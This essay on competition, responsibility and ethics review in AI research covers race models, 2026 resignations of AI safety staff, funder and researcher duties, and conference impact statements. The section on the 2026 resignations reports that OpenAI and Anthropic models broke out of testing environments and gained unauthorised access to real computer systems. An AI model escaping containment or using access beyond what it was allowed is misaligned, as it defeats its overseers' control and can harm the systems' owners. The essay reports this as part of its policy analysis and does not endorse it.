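Teams are less cautious when they have more rivals because each has less to lose by taking risks. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra risk matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely with more rivals. If the teams are equal, each faces the consequences of its own recklessness half the time when there are two teams, but only a tenth of the time when there are ten.

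| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

These figures are for *µ* = 1. Doubling *µ*, which makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting, has the same effect as halving the enmity.

More surprisingly, information increases the danger. If the two teams in the example know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A leader who knows a rival is close behind, for instance, has a particular reason to hurry. Extra teams generally add to the danger too, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

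### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues note that their model is simplified. Real teams may dislike some rivals more than others, be unsure how safe their own work is, and adjust as the race goes on.

One simplification that matters more for misuse is the theoretical model's assumption that no outcome is worse for the reckless team than a disaster. But when someone uses a published AI model to make fake nudes, the team that made it can carry on almost as before. A team that escapes the consequences has even less reason to be careful than the theoretical model implies.

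Other omissions may lead the model to overstate the danger of competition. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators, all of whom can penalize carelessness. It has a single prize, whereas competing AI companies can sell their products side by side for years. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but they can help a company win sales if a business customer prefers the safer of two chatbots. Competition can even improve safety when the buyer is the person who would be hurt. This works much less well for misuse, because the victims usually have no part in the sale.

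The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts, but the model does show that dangerous races don't require malicious or stupid people. Both teams in the example would prefer the safer outcome, but neither can reach it alone.

### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic because neither it nor its competitors were acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026, Associated Press). He said OpenAI and Anthropic were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. According to PBS, both companies had disclosed that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

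Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of what Coxon had said, according to Fortune (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. These statements confirm that staff take the danger seriously, but not that rivalry caused the company to skip a particular precaution.

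David Robinson's criticism, a month later, was about OpenAI's working methods. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches and resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that the company was rushing from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He also objected to releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear, which he thought "guarantees periodic failures", with larger failures as systems improve (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

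Both men knew the companies from the inside, and both described the kind of pressure the race model predicts. But these accounts are a skewed sample, because employees who think their company is careful enough don't usually resign and write essays about it. Robinson's complaint might also apply to a company with no rivals, since trial and error is a common way to develop software. Both men were worried mainly about AI systems getting out of control. Hurrying would plausibly also weaken checks for misuse, but that is an inference.

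In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. The New Yorker found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew. This fits the idea that safety work loses out when resources are scarce. However, PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after the summer's incidents while they added monitoring. Rivals can evidently still slow down, at least briefly and after something has gone wrong in public.

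In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". It raises the same difficulty as Open Philanthropy's grant. People who stay may be able to change decisions, but they also contribute their skills and reputation to the company. If all the cautious employees left, a company might slow down somewhat, which would help, but it might also lose the people most likely to object to a risky launch. Hubinger took a third option by staying and publicly agreeing with Coxon, but this works only while the employer tolerates it.

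### Could the companies agree to slow down?

The two teams in the example could escape the race by agreeing to keep their safety at 0.8, and both would gain. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

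That is an allegation, and several executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything. Still, the subscribers have a point about incentives. Companies that agree to delay their next models save money, while customers wait longer for a better product. A safety agreement differs from an ordinary cartel if it also prevents harm to people outside the market, but a court would need some way to tell which it was looking at, and companies have an obvious motive to describe a cartel as a safety agreement.

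The leaders disagreed about how much the law hindered them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow exemption to allow talks about safety, whereas Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both could be right, because a company can improve its own filters without permission but can't ensure on its own that its rivals will wait while it does so.

### Why do commercial models have more safeguards?

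Epoch AI found safeguards for about 95% of frontier language models, nearly all of them commercial, but for only 1.4% of the other models in its database, most of which came from universities. If competition made people careless, we would expect the most competitive developers to have the fewest safeguards.

This is partly because many biology models may not need safeguards, and university groups seldom have staff to test for misuse. The other reason is probably that some developers suffer much more than others when something goes wrong. If a chatbot helps a criminal, journalists will name the company that runs it, and customers, courts and politicians may all react. A protein model's authors face much less of this. In the previous section's example, an author had no selfish reason to run a check unless she bore at least a tenth of the expected harm. A doctoral student almost certainly bears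 less than that, though a famous company may well bear that much.

Companies that charge for access have a commercial reason to keep a model on their own servers, where they can filter requests. A university group that wants other scientists to use and cite its model has a reason to publish the weights, because that is the easiest way to get the model adopted.

Academics also compete to publish, and they have no customers who might leave over a missing safeguard. So the contrast in Epoch AI's figures isn't between groups that compete and groups that don't.

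The figures also don't measure how good the safeguards are. In the race model, each team chooses how much safety to provide, and a company under pressure could keep its filters but give its testers two weeks instead of six. Better evidence would be a record of how long each company tested each model before launch, and whether that time shrank when a rival was about to release a model.

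## Are researchers and funders responsible for what others do with the work?

When somebody misuses published research, that person is the first to blame. People disagree about whether the researchers or their funders share any of the responsibility. *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists* (Ehni, 2008) separates two meanings of "responsibility". One is a duty to look after someone or something, as parents have for a child. The other is responsibility for something that has already gone wrong, usually because a person neglected such a duty.

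### Negligence and recklessness

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) borrows the categories of recklessness and negligence from the law. People are reckless when they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent when they create one without knowing it but should have known. Her example is a man who burns the brush off his field in a dry summer. He is negligent if he never thinks about how to control the fire, and reckless if he sees the danger and lights it anyway. In both cases he is responsible for the damage to his neighbour's property, even though he didn't intend it.

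Careless research is a form of negligence, and opportunistic research is usually a form of recklessness in which the motive is gain. To gain prestige, for example, a foundation might discount a danger it believes to be serious, when the project is in fact well worth the risk. That is opportunistic but not reckless, because the foundation has behaved badly without creating an unreasonable risk. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose definitions Heather Douglas uses, counts wilful blindness as negligence, though it seems closer to opportunism.

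Heather Douglas holds that scientists have the same duty to take care as drivers do, and that scientists can do more damage. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes a 2005 statement by the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, that "individual good conscience does not justify ignoring the possible misuse" of one's work. Academies in more than 60 countries endorsed the statement. But there are several well-known arguments for excusing scientists from this responsibility.

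### Is knowledge neutral?

The oldest argument is that knowledge does nothing by itself, that people can put it to good or bad use, and that only those who choose the bad use are to blame. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin took roughly this view when he said that the use and misuse of knowledge were a matter for "politicians, engineers and technologists".

Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, quotes Guillemin and replies that some household cleaning products contain chemicals that people can also use to make illegal drugs, and most of us think the manufacturer should consider this when choosing its customers. The chemicals are as neutral as any equation, but that has no bearing on whether the manufacturer sold them sensibly.

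Guillemin's defenders could answer that a drum of chemicals is much closer to a drug laboratory than an equation is to a weapon. This is often true, but it depends on what the researcher has made. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, describes three views, which place the potential for misuse in the thing itself, in the user's intentions or in the social setting. He prefers the social view but keeps elements of the others. A theorem about how fast a training method converges is close to neutral on any of these views, but a collection of faces labelled by ethnicity is not, because the labels make it easier to sort people by ethnicity, which some police forces already want to do.

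### Is science too valuable to interrupt?

In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that understanding nature requires scientists' full ability, so they cannot accept any handicaps. On this view, knowledge is valuable enough to override other moral claims, and worrying about its misuse gets in the way of producing it.

The first of these premises, that truth comes before everything else, has unacceptable implications. If it were true, Heather Douglas points out, parents would willingly hand over their children for chemical testing, since controlled experiments on people would be the best way to learn what the chemicals do. Thomas Douglas adds that governments could fund hospitals and schools only to the extent that they helped science. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) treat freedom of inquiry as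 a human right and presume that research is permissible unless there is a special reason against it, but they think the right to life can override that freedom.

A more modest defence appeals to a division of labour. Defence lawyers needn't report a client's past crimes, because uncovering them is someone else's job. Perhaps scientists could likewise pursue the truth while specialists check for misuse. This would avoid doing the same work twice, and the specialists would know more about security than the scientists.

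Thomas Douglas considers this the most promising argument for an exemption, but he finds two problems with it. First, lawyers can rely on the police and prosecutors, whereas ethics boards mostly don't look at misuse, and he wrote in 2014 that most funders didn't either. Second, even if the specialists did their job, it would still be worth asking scientists for a quick look when the danger was clear and severe, since this would rarely be necessary and might prevent something terrible.

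Heather Douglas warns scientists that the exemption would also take away their independence. Researchers make many important choices during a project, and some never appear in the published paper. Anyone who took over all their responsibility would have to follow each choice and have the power to change it. She gives the example of the physicist Hans Bethe, who checked before the first test of a plutonium bomb that the explosion couldn't set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. She asks who else could have foreseen the problem and ruled it out.

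But her example concerns an accident, and Bethe knew more about chain reactions than any outsider. Many outsiders know more about secret police than a computer scientist does, so for misuse, the case for leaving everything to the scientists is weaker than she suggests.

### What could anyone have foreseen?

Research is unpredictable, and nobody can have a duty to prevent what they couldn't foresee. But this excuses researchers only if no misuse is foreseeable.

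Thomas Douglas distinguishes uncertainty about what a project will discover from uncertainty about how people will use the discovery. The Australian scientists who made the lethal mousepox virus were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice, and Miller and Selgelid think nobody could realistically have predicted the danger. That unpredictability is a good excuse for doing such an experiment, but by the time researchers write their paper, they know what they have found and can think again before publishing.

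Some uncertainty about how others will use the work remains, but it is seldom total. Suppose a researcher believes there is between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 20 chance that a government will use her dataset to persecute 2,000 people. The expected number of victims is between 2 and 100. That range is too wide to compare precisely with the benefits, but leaving misuse out of her decision amounts to assuming zero victims, which is outside the range. Miller and Selgelid rightly warn against trusting such estimates too much, because attackers and defenders change their behaviour in response to each other.

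A stronger version of the argument is that foreseeing misuse is possible but takes too much effort. If every experiment needed weeks of security analysis, little research would get done. Thomas Douglas replies that a specialist agency could do most of the analysis, and that rules of thumb take almost no effort to apply. One such rule is that research with obvious military uses is more likely than other research to be used in war.

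It is harder to say how much foresight to expect. Heather Douglas would hold researchers to what a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. She thinks this is easier to establish for scientists than for most people, because they belong to close communities that discuss the implications of their work. But if colleagues set the standard, everyone is excused in a field where nobody discusses misuse, and in drug discovery hardly anyone did. A fairer test would be whether the researchers could easily have consulted someone who would have seen the danger.

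### "Someone else would have done it"

This excuse needs two premises:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if it wouldn't have happened without them.
2. Somebody else would soon have published the same thing.

The second is a factual claim that people often make without checking, and how much harm publication adds can depend heavily on how long "soon" is. Ehni describes a sweeping version from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that bans were too easy to evade and that science would produce every truth in the long run. That could take a very long time, however. In January 2012 the scientists working on the altered bird flu agreed to stop for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, although Thomas Douglas notes that any of them could have broken it. A year may be enough time to write a regulation or prepare a defence. Such a pause would be harder to arrange in AI, because far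 more people can train a face-recognition model than can work safely with a deadly virus.

The first premise is even less plausible, because it would excuse a policeman who tortures a prisoner as long as a colleague was willing to do it. Thomas Douglas suggests that researchers have a reason not to join a group that wrongfully enables harm, even if each member adds almost nothing. Many people think the same about their own carbon emissions.

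Someone might object that refusing to take part then achieves nothing except a clear conscience, and may leave the field to less scrupulous people. This is partly right. If a careful group publishes first without the most dangerous part of its data, and its rival then loses interest, the careful group has probably done some good. But this argument defends only groups that are more careful than their rivals, not those that release exactly what their rivals would have released.

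### The wrongdoer's free choice

Misuse also differs from a flood or a software fault because somebody decides to commit it. Lawyers sometimes treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation from an earlier act. The moral version of this argument is that wrongdoers choose freely and are therefore fully responsible, so nobody earlier in the chain is responsible at all.

The conclusion follows only if one person's full responsibility leaves none for anyone else, and we don't usually judge people that way. If a caretaker leaves a building unlocked and it is burgled, the burglar is fully to blame for the burglary, but the caretaker can still be fired for leaving it unlocked.

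Ehni compares a scientist whose results help an attacker with someone who leaves a pile of stones lying about. In most places this is innocent, unlike paying someone to throw a stone through a window. But it may be negligent if people nearby are looking for stones to throw and the scientist should have known this. Ehni thinks the scientist then bears a low degree of responsibility, probably without legal consequences. In Upworthy Science's *Who’s Responsible If a Scientist’s Work Is Used for Harm?*, Heather Douglas agrees that the attackers would deserve the most blame, but says the scientists may share it if the misuse was easy to foresee.

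Ehni's scientist doesn't knowingly contribute to the attack. Opportunists are worse, because they know that some people are looking for work to misuse and leave theirs available anyway. A "low degree" of responsibility seems too lenient for them.

Responsibility is greater when a contribution is specific to the harm, when the warning is definite and when the contributor could reasonably have acted differently. These conditions keep everyone from being responsible for everything. A company that supplies a secret police force with electricity, for example, bears less responsibility because it gives the police no special help with persecution and would have to cut off a whole district to stop them. Most AI research falls somewhere between this case and one that clearly meets all three conditions.

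### When many people contribute

A contributor to a harm doesn't become less responsible because others contributed too. If three lifeguards all go to lunch at the same time and a child drowns, each of them has failed completely, and a fourth absent lifeguard wouldn't make the other three any less guilty. A researcher might claim only a fiftieth of the responsibility for a harm with 50 contributors, but this treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided. Williams-Jones writes that responsibility for dual-use research is distributed because nobody oversees everything that happens to the results, "not because responsibility is diminished".

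Relying on others to catch a danger can make the harm more likely. If four parties each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a danger in a project, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each of them relaxes because three others are looking, and their chance of noticing falls to 10%, the chance that all four miss it rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A single attentive checker would miss it only 50% of the time. In practice, people in the same field share blind spots, so even the 6% figure is too low.

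*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) reports that scholars agree every party has duties, from individual researchers to the international community. This agreement is of little use until someone specifies what each party should do. The paper also argues that few if any parties are fulfilling their duties, but some of its evidence is that scholars keep proposing reforms, which they would probably also do if the system worked fairly well.

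### Are scientists alone responsible?

Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, begin with what they call the maximalist claim, that scientists alone are responsible for dealing with the risk of misuse because they are well placed to judge it. They first reject the opposite view, that science is too important for scientists to spend time on misuse. Their reason is that the benefits of science don't always outweigh the risks. Then they consider two ways scientists could handle the risks by themselves.

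Scientists could follow the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before there is proof. Lev and Keren object that it gives little guidance. A researcher with a risky medical dataset wouldn't learn from it whether to delete the data, delay publication or remove a few columns, and withholding the data might also lead to deaths. Alternatively, scientists could weigh the risks against the benefits. This gives clearer answers, but Lev and Keren think scientists are prone to get them wrong because they are biased and don't know enough. Lev and Keren would divide the duties between scientists and others who can produce a more complete and less biased analysis.

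The point about bias is persuasive, since a student who needs one more paper is a poor judge of whether to publish it. But outsiders can be biased too. A security official may lose her job over an attack she failed to prevent, while nobody will blame her for a treatment that arrived five years late.

Miller and Selgelid suggest dividing the judgement among different experts. Scientists are best at judging whether a project might produce something dangerous, while security experts are better at judging whether anybody would use it, and public health experts at judging how many people would suffer. For AI, people who work with victims of stalking or persecution might be more useful than public health experts. Miller and Selgelid also recommend looking for a third option before choosing between publishing and not publishing, because a different design may remove most of the danger and keep most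 of the benefit.

Scientists still have duties of their own. *Taking due care* (Kuhlau and colleagues, 2008) examined several duties proposed for life scientists and found them reasonable, "although not unconditionally". They include limiting access to dangerous materials, not sharing sensitive information and reporting activities of concern, according to *Between Scylla and Charybdis*. Conditions matter because a doctoral student can't report a concern if there is nobody to report it to. According to the Ethics Blog, Frida Kuhlau later held that researchers must learn to deliberate about such risks themselves instead of leaving them to bureaucratic rules, but shouldn't have to do it alone.

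Ehni would place less of the responsibility on individuals. He regards the duties as "imperfect" in Kant's sense, meaning that people can use their judgement about when and how to fulfil them, and he wants institutions to take over as much of the burden as possible.

### What funders owe

Most of this debate is about scientists, but funders are in some ways better placed to prevent misuse. A funder can refuse a project before a student has spent three years on it or there is a dataset to copy. It also sees many projects at once, so it may notice risks that the individual laboratories miss. Suppose one laboratory applies to collect labelled faces, another to recognise people on cheap cameras and a third to link sightings across a city. Each project might look harmless to the people who proposed it, but a programme officer who reads all three applications could recognise that together they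 describe a tracking system.

Consistency is another reason to hold funders responsible. Many funders choose projects partly for their likely benefits, such as new medicines, and those benefits usually depend on what other people do with the results. A funder that takes credit for good uses of the results can't reasonably deny all responsibility for harmful ones.

Funders are further from the harm than their applicants and may understand the technology less well. This limits what they can know, but they can still ask applicants about the risks. Funders might object that fear of blame would lead them to pay only for dull research, but they can accept responsibility without refusing every risky project, because if a researcher is justified in taking a risk, a funder is justified in paying for the work.

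In 2005 three British funders of medical and biological research, the BBSRC, the MRC and the Wellcome Trust, issued a joint statement on misuse. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* quotes their view that research should be reviewed at institutional, national and international levels, and that researchers need to identify and report possible problems. This is sensible, but a funder that relies only on applicants to report problems is relying on the people with the strongest reason not to, since they may lose the grant.

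News reports about a misused tool tend to name the company that sold it, and sometimes the laboratory that invented it, but rarely the funder of the research. A funder can therefore be partly responsible for a harm without being publicly embarrassed by it. Blaming funders afterwards won't do much to improve their behaviour, which is a reason to settle their duties in advance.

### A face-recognition dataset

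Suppose a science agency funds research to make face recognition equally accurate for all ethnic groups. A doctoral student collects 200,000 photographs and labels each one by ethnicity so researchers can compare error rates. Her supervisor tells her to put everything online because open datasets get cited. The university's ethics board asks whether the people in the photographs consented, and approves the project. Two years later, a foreign company uses the labels to train a system that picks out members of a persecuted minority on street cameras, and the police use it to follow them to their places of worship.

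The police and the company are most to blame. The research had a decent purpose, but the labels that help measure unfairness can also train a model to sort people by ethnicity. If this happened in 2026, the misuse was foreseeable, because China's use of visual recognition against the Uyghurs was already public knowledge.

| | Best placed to know | Able to change | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | What the labels reveal | How she collects and labels the photographs | Raise the danger early and record the answer |
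| Supervisor | How other groups use such datasets | Whether and how to release the data | Ask an outside expert before release, and protect a student who objects |
| University | Where to find legal and regional expertise | Who reviews the project, and what happens to the data later | Make somebody responsible for misuse, and act on complaints |
| Funder | What its other grants are producing | The project's aims, budget and rules on openness | Ask about misuse before paying, and fund a safer design or refuse |

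The supervisor probably bears the most responsibility of the four. He has the experience to foresee the problem and the authority to delay the release, and he gains from the citations. If the student never thought about misuse, she was only mildly negligent, because nobody had taught her to consider it. If she raised it, and he agreed that the danger was serious but wanted the citations, he was reckless and she had done most of what anyone could ask.

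She could still have refused to upload the data, at the risk of losing her degree. In *The moral terrain of science*, Heather Douglas distinguishes the minimum we can demand of scientists from the ideal. Refusing would be admirable, but it is more than we can demand of someone whose career depends on the person giving the instruction.

The ethics board's approval covered only the people in the photographs, so it doesn't excuse the university. *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research* (2021) argues that ethics committees aren't solely responsible for approving research.

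How responsible the funder is depends on what it asked for. If its call for proposals required ethnic labels and open data, the funder chose both features that made the dataset dangerous, and the student has some excuse for following its instructions. If it asked only for fairer face recognition, the group made those choices, and the funder is at fault for not asking about them.

The university also had a third option, of the kind Miller and Selgelid recommend. To compare error rates, it could have kept the photographs on its own computers and scored models that other researchers sent in. The foreign company could still have collected photographs, but it would have had to do the work itself. A doctoral student can't keep a scoring service running for years, so while she could notice the danger and her supervisor could choose the safer design, the funder would probably have had to pay for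 it.

Suppose all four had done their part, and a thief had then stolen the photographs from a well-protected server. Heinrichs and Aslan argue in *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results* that people who have taken due care to predict and reduce misuse owe only "agent regret" afterwards. A driver feels this after hitting a child through no fault of his own, and it differs from both guilt and a bystander's sadness. Regret should probably come with some practical help, such as warning the people at risk. By then the student may have left and the grant will have ended, so the university needs to decide at the start who will respond to reports of misuse.

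## Do impact statements and ethics checklists change research?

In early 2020 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference announced that every paper submitted that year had to include a statement of its "broader impact", discussing ethical aspects and future effects on society, both good and bad. Some computer scientists had proposed something similar in 2018, but requiring it of every paper was new.

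The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it didn't apply to them. The organisers gave little other guidance, and what they said about the consequences was confusing. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that they promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers. Of those who had submitted a paper, more than 75% believed that the conference hadn't taken the statements into account at all, and most had spent less than two hours on theirs.

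NeurIPS also began an ethics review in 2020. Reviewers could flag papers, and ethics advisers then assessed those that were technically strong. The advisers assessed 13 papers, of which the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their impact statements or remove problematic data (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*).

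### What authors wrote in 2020

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to see which authors had opted out. About 10% had, ranging from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words. The shortest were two words, "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

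Misuse was not a dominant theme. The word "privacy" appeared 403 times in the 1,898 statements, "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times. At most 6% of the statements contained "malicious", though authors can describe misuse in other words. The 96 computer-vision papers had slightly shorter statements than average, although many surveillance patents use results from computer vision.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 impact statements and recorded which good and bad effects the authors mentioned and what they recommended doing about the bad ones.

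| Topic | Mentioned as an effect | Authors recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Not counted |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | 6% |
| Privacy, including surveillance | 19% | 5% |
| Environment | 10% | 1% |
| Fake media and misinformation | 6% | Not counted separately |
| Safe and effective use of AI in general | Not counted | 21% |

Recommendations for safe use included better ways to detect deepfakes, and possibly regulation. Only 24% of the statements indicated who should act, such as companies, policymakers or other researchers. Some authors argued that no action was necessary. One group wrote that its method improved existing abilities without adding a new one, and so was "unlikely to facilitate misuse". That may be true, but the group would need to compare its method with the tools abusers already have to show it.

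Still, the requirement changed what people wrote. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues found that only 1% of influential papers from earlier years discussed any potential harm. Their sample isn't directly comparable, but the gap is far too large to come from the choice of papers alone.

### What people expected from the statements

Prunkl and colleagues listed the benefits and risks of the requirement before anyone had studied the final statements. Ashurst and colleagues later checked the list against the statements. Ashurst worked on both papers, so she was partly checking her own predictions.

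| Expected effect | Evidence from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Researchers anticipate harms sooner | Some named specific dangers, but nobody has compared their predictions with later events |
| People act on the warnings | Unknown |
| Researchers reflect on their work | 90% wrote something, and some surveyed authors valued the thinking most |
| The field learns which risks it agrees on, and who can help | Privacy, bias, robustness and safety recurred, and 16% of surveyed authors sought outside help |
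| Statements are poor | Many were short, and they tended to favour the positive |
| The exercise trivialises ethics | The many very short statements suggest this |
| Researchers resent it | Surveyed authors called it a burden, and some people complained on social media |
| Readers feel safer than they should | Unknown |
| Researchers conclude that ethics is an afterthought | Unknown |
| The field splits into camps | Unknown |

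The evidence is strongest that these requirements make researchers reflect and that the resulting statements are often poor. Both could be true, since a requirement that takes most people an hour or two will produce many thin paragraphs and a few good ones. It is unclear whether anyone acts on the warnings, which matters because they can't reduce harm otherwise.

### The checklist of 2021

After one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist about reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. The new organisers said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. For one item, authors reported whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. The discussion could appear anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. Everyone got an extra page, which they could use for other content, such as another experiment.

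For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the accepted papers of 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of 2,334, or 33%. The year before, when statements were compulsory, about 90% of papers had contained at least an attempt. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a phrase search can miss some discussions, but the team read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion in any of them. The fall is strong evidence that most authors had written their 2020 statements because they had to.

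The team then read 231 of the 768 discussions closely. In 14% of them, authors mentioned malicious users, such as people who might make deepfakes or spy on others. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five of the 231 (2%) had put one into practice. At that rate, about 17 of the 768 would have done so, fewer than 1% of the conference's accepted papers. One of the five measures was a faster algorithm that saved energy, which doesn't address misuse.

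The prompt did get some authors to notice serious dangers. At least one paper in the sample acknowledged that its method could help develop biochemical weapons, a kind of risk that had never occurred to the drug-discovery researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. But Liu and colleagues complain that authors who raise such severe harms don't always explain why the benefits outweigh them. They also worry that authors who write every year that misuse is beyond their control may come to believe it.

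### Exchanges with ethics reviewers

Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. The sample leaves out 215 rejected papers whose reviews were private. Reviewers asked authors to add material in 67% of the reviews and to remove something in only 6%. About half of the reviews recommended identifying or discussing a problem, while 27% recommended action to reduce the harm.

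Authors answered 56 of the reviews and were always willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. But by then they had seen their technical scores, and the conference checked the changes only when acceptance depended on them. Some authors also defended themselves by listing benefits. When ethics reviewers raised concerns about one paper, including surveillance, its authors replied that the technology could help in noisy video calls and in conversations with people who can't speak, which are valuable uses but don't make surveillance less likely.

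In 14 of the reviews, the ethics reviewer attributed the problem to a whole field. One wrote that the potential for malicious use didn't "seem particularly unique" to the paper's image-generating method, and so shouldn't prevent its acceptance. It's fair not to blame one paper's authors for a problem the whole field shares. But reviewers could say the same of every paper in the field, and then they would never object to any of them.

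### Which papers get flagged

The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 describe their ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive" (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*). Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, 52 of them for harmful applications. The conference accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, which all eight met, and rejected one on ethical grounds. A separate track for datasets rejected another paper, partly for ethical reasons.

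Whether a paper got flagged depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment, two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Flagging at random would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by enough to be reliable. The ethics specialists also disagreed on 26% of the papers that two of them reviewed. Both saw no problem in about 35% of these papers, and both saw one in 39%.

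Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that nobody had flagged. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that they had to do this again the following year. Misuse is best documented in some of these areas, so reviewers were missing fairly obvious cases. Of the 419 papers flagged in the main track in 2022, 103 had no apparent ethical problem.

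NeurIPS (2023) later reported that the share of flagged papers had fallen from 4.4% to 3.8%. Most of the fall came from the datasets track, where the rate dropped from 25% to 11%, while the main track's rate barely changed. Flags for harmful applications in the main track rose from 47 to 76, though partly because reviewers now had to give a reason for every flag. The ethics chairs took the overall fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That reading is generous, because flagging is so inconsistent that small changes in the rate are weak evidence about the papers.

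### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and still makes a separate impact section optional, but it tells authors to consider negative effects on society. It tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not a reason for rejection, and it wants them to reward authors who are open about possible harms. This is sensible, because authors who expect to be punished for honesty will keep quiet.

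NeurIPS can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality, but only in extreme cases. Ethics reviewers comment on the paper, and the programme chairs decide whether to reject it. Liu and colleagues date this power to 2021, although the organisers had already threatened such rejections in 2020.

Since 2023 NeurIPS has also had a full code of ethics. Under the code, authors should consider foreseeable misuse that could injure or kill people, and whether others could use the work for fraud, harassment or impersonation. The conference refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors should release high-risk models with safeguards, for example by making users agree to rules of conduct. The conference can investigate a breach even after the event and withdraw a paper's published status.

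The code also requires authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results. That can mean source code, data or weights, although a description may be enough. A group with a dangerous model can therefore withhold some things, but the code gives little guidance on which.

Prunkl and colleagues describe several networking conferences that require institutional review board approval for studies involving users and also make their own ethical assessment. These reviews cover harm done during the research, not later misuse. In 2015 one of the conferences, SIGCOMM, published a study that had tested internet censorship through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge, but put a note about the ethical controversy at the top of the paper.

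NAACL, a conference on language research, ran its own ethics review in 2021 and accepted seven papers conditionally. Its ethics chairs hoped that reviewers would eventually consider effects on society as routinely as they consider clear definitions. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* explains that most of the conditions required authors to clarify how they had handled research on people, which again is a separate issue from misuse.

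### The 73,922 answers from EMNLP

Most conferences on language research now share a checklist of 23 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". One of the few questions that every author must answer is whether the paper discusses potential risks. EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, published the completed checklists of its accepted papers in 2025.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, extracted 73,922 checklist answers from all 3,214 papers. They used a language model to read the forms, then checked 71 papers by hand and found three errors among 2,911 items.

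In the main track, which had 1,809 papers, they found that:

- 53% of authors dismissed the question about risks.
- 45% of the explanations for answering "no", across all questions, were blank or no longer than ten words.
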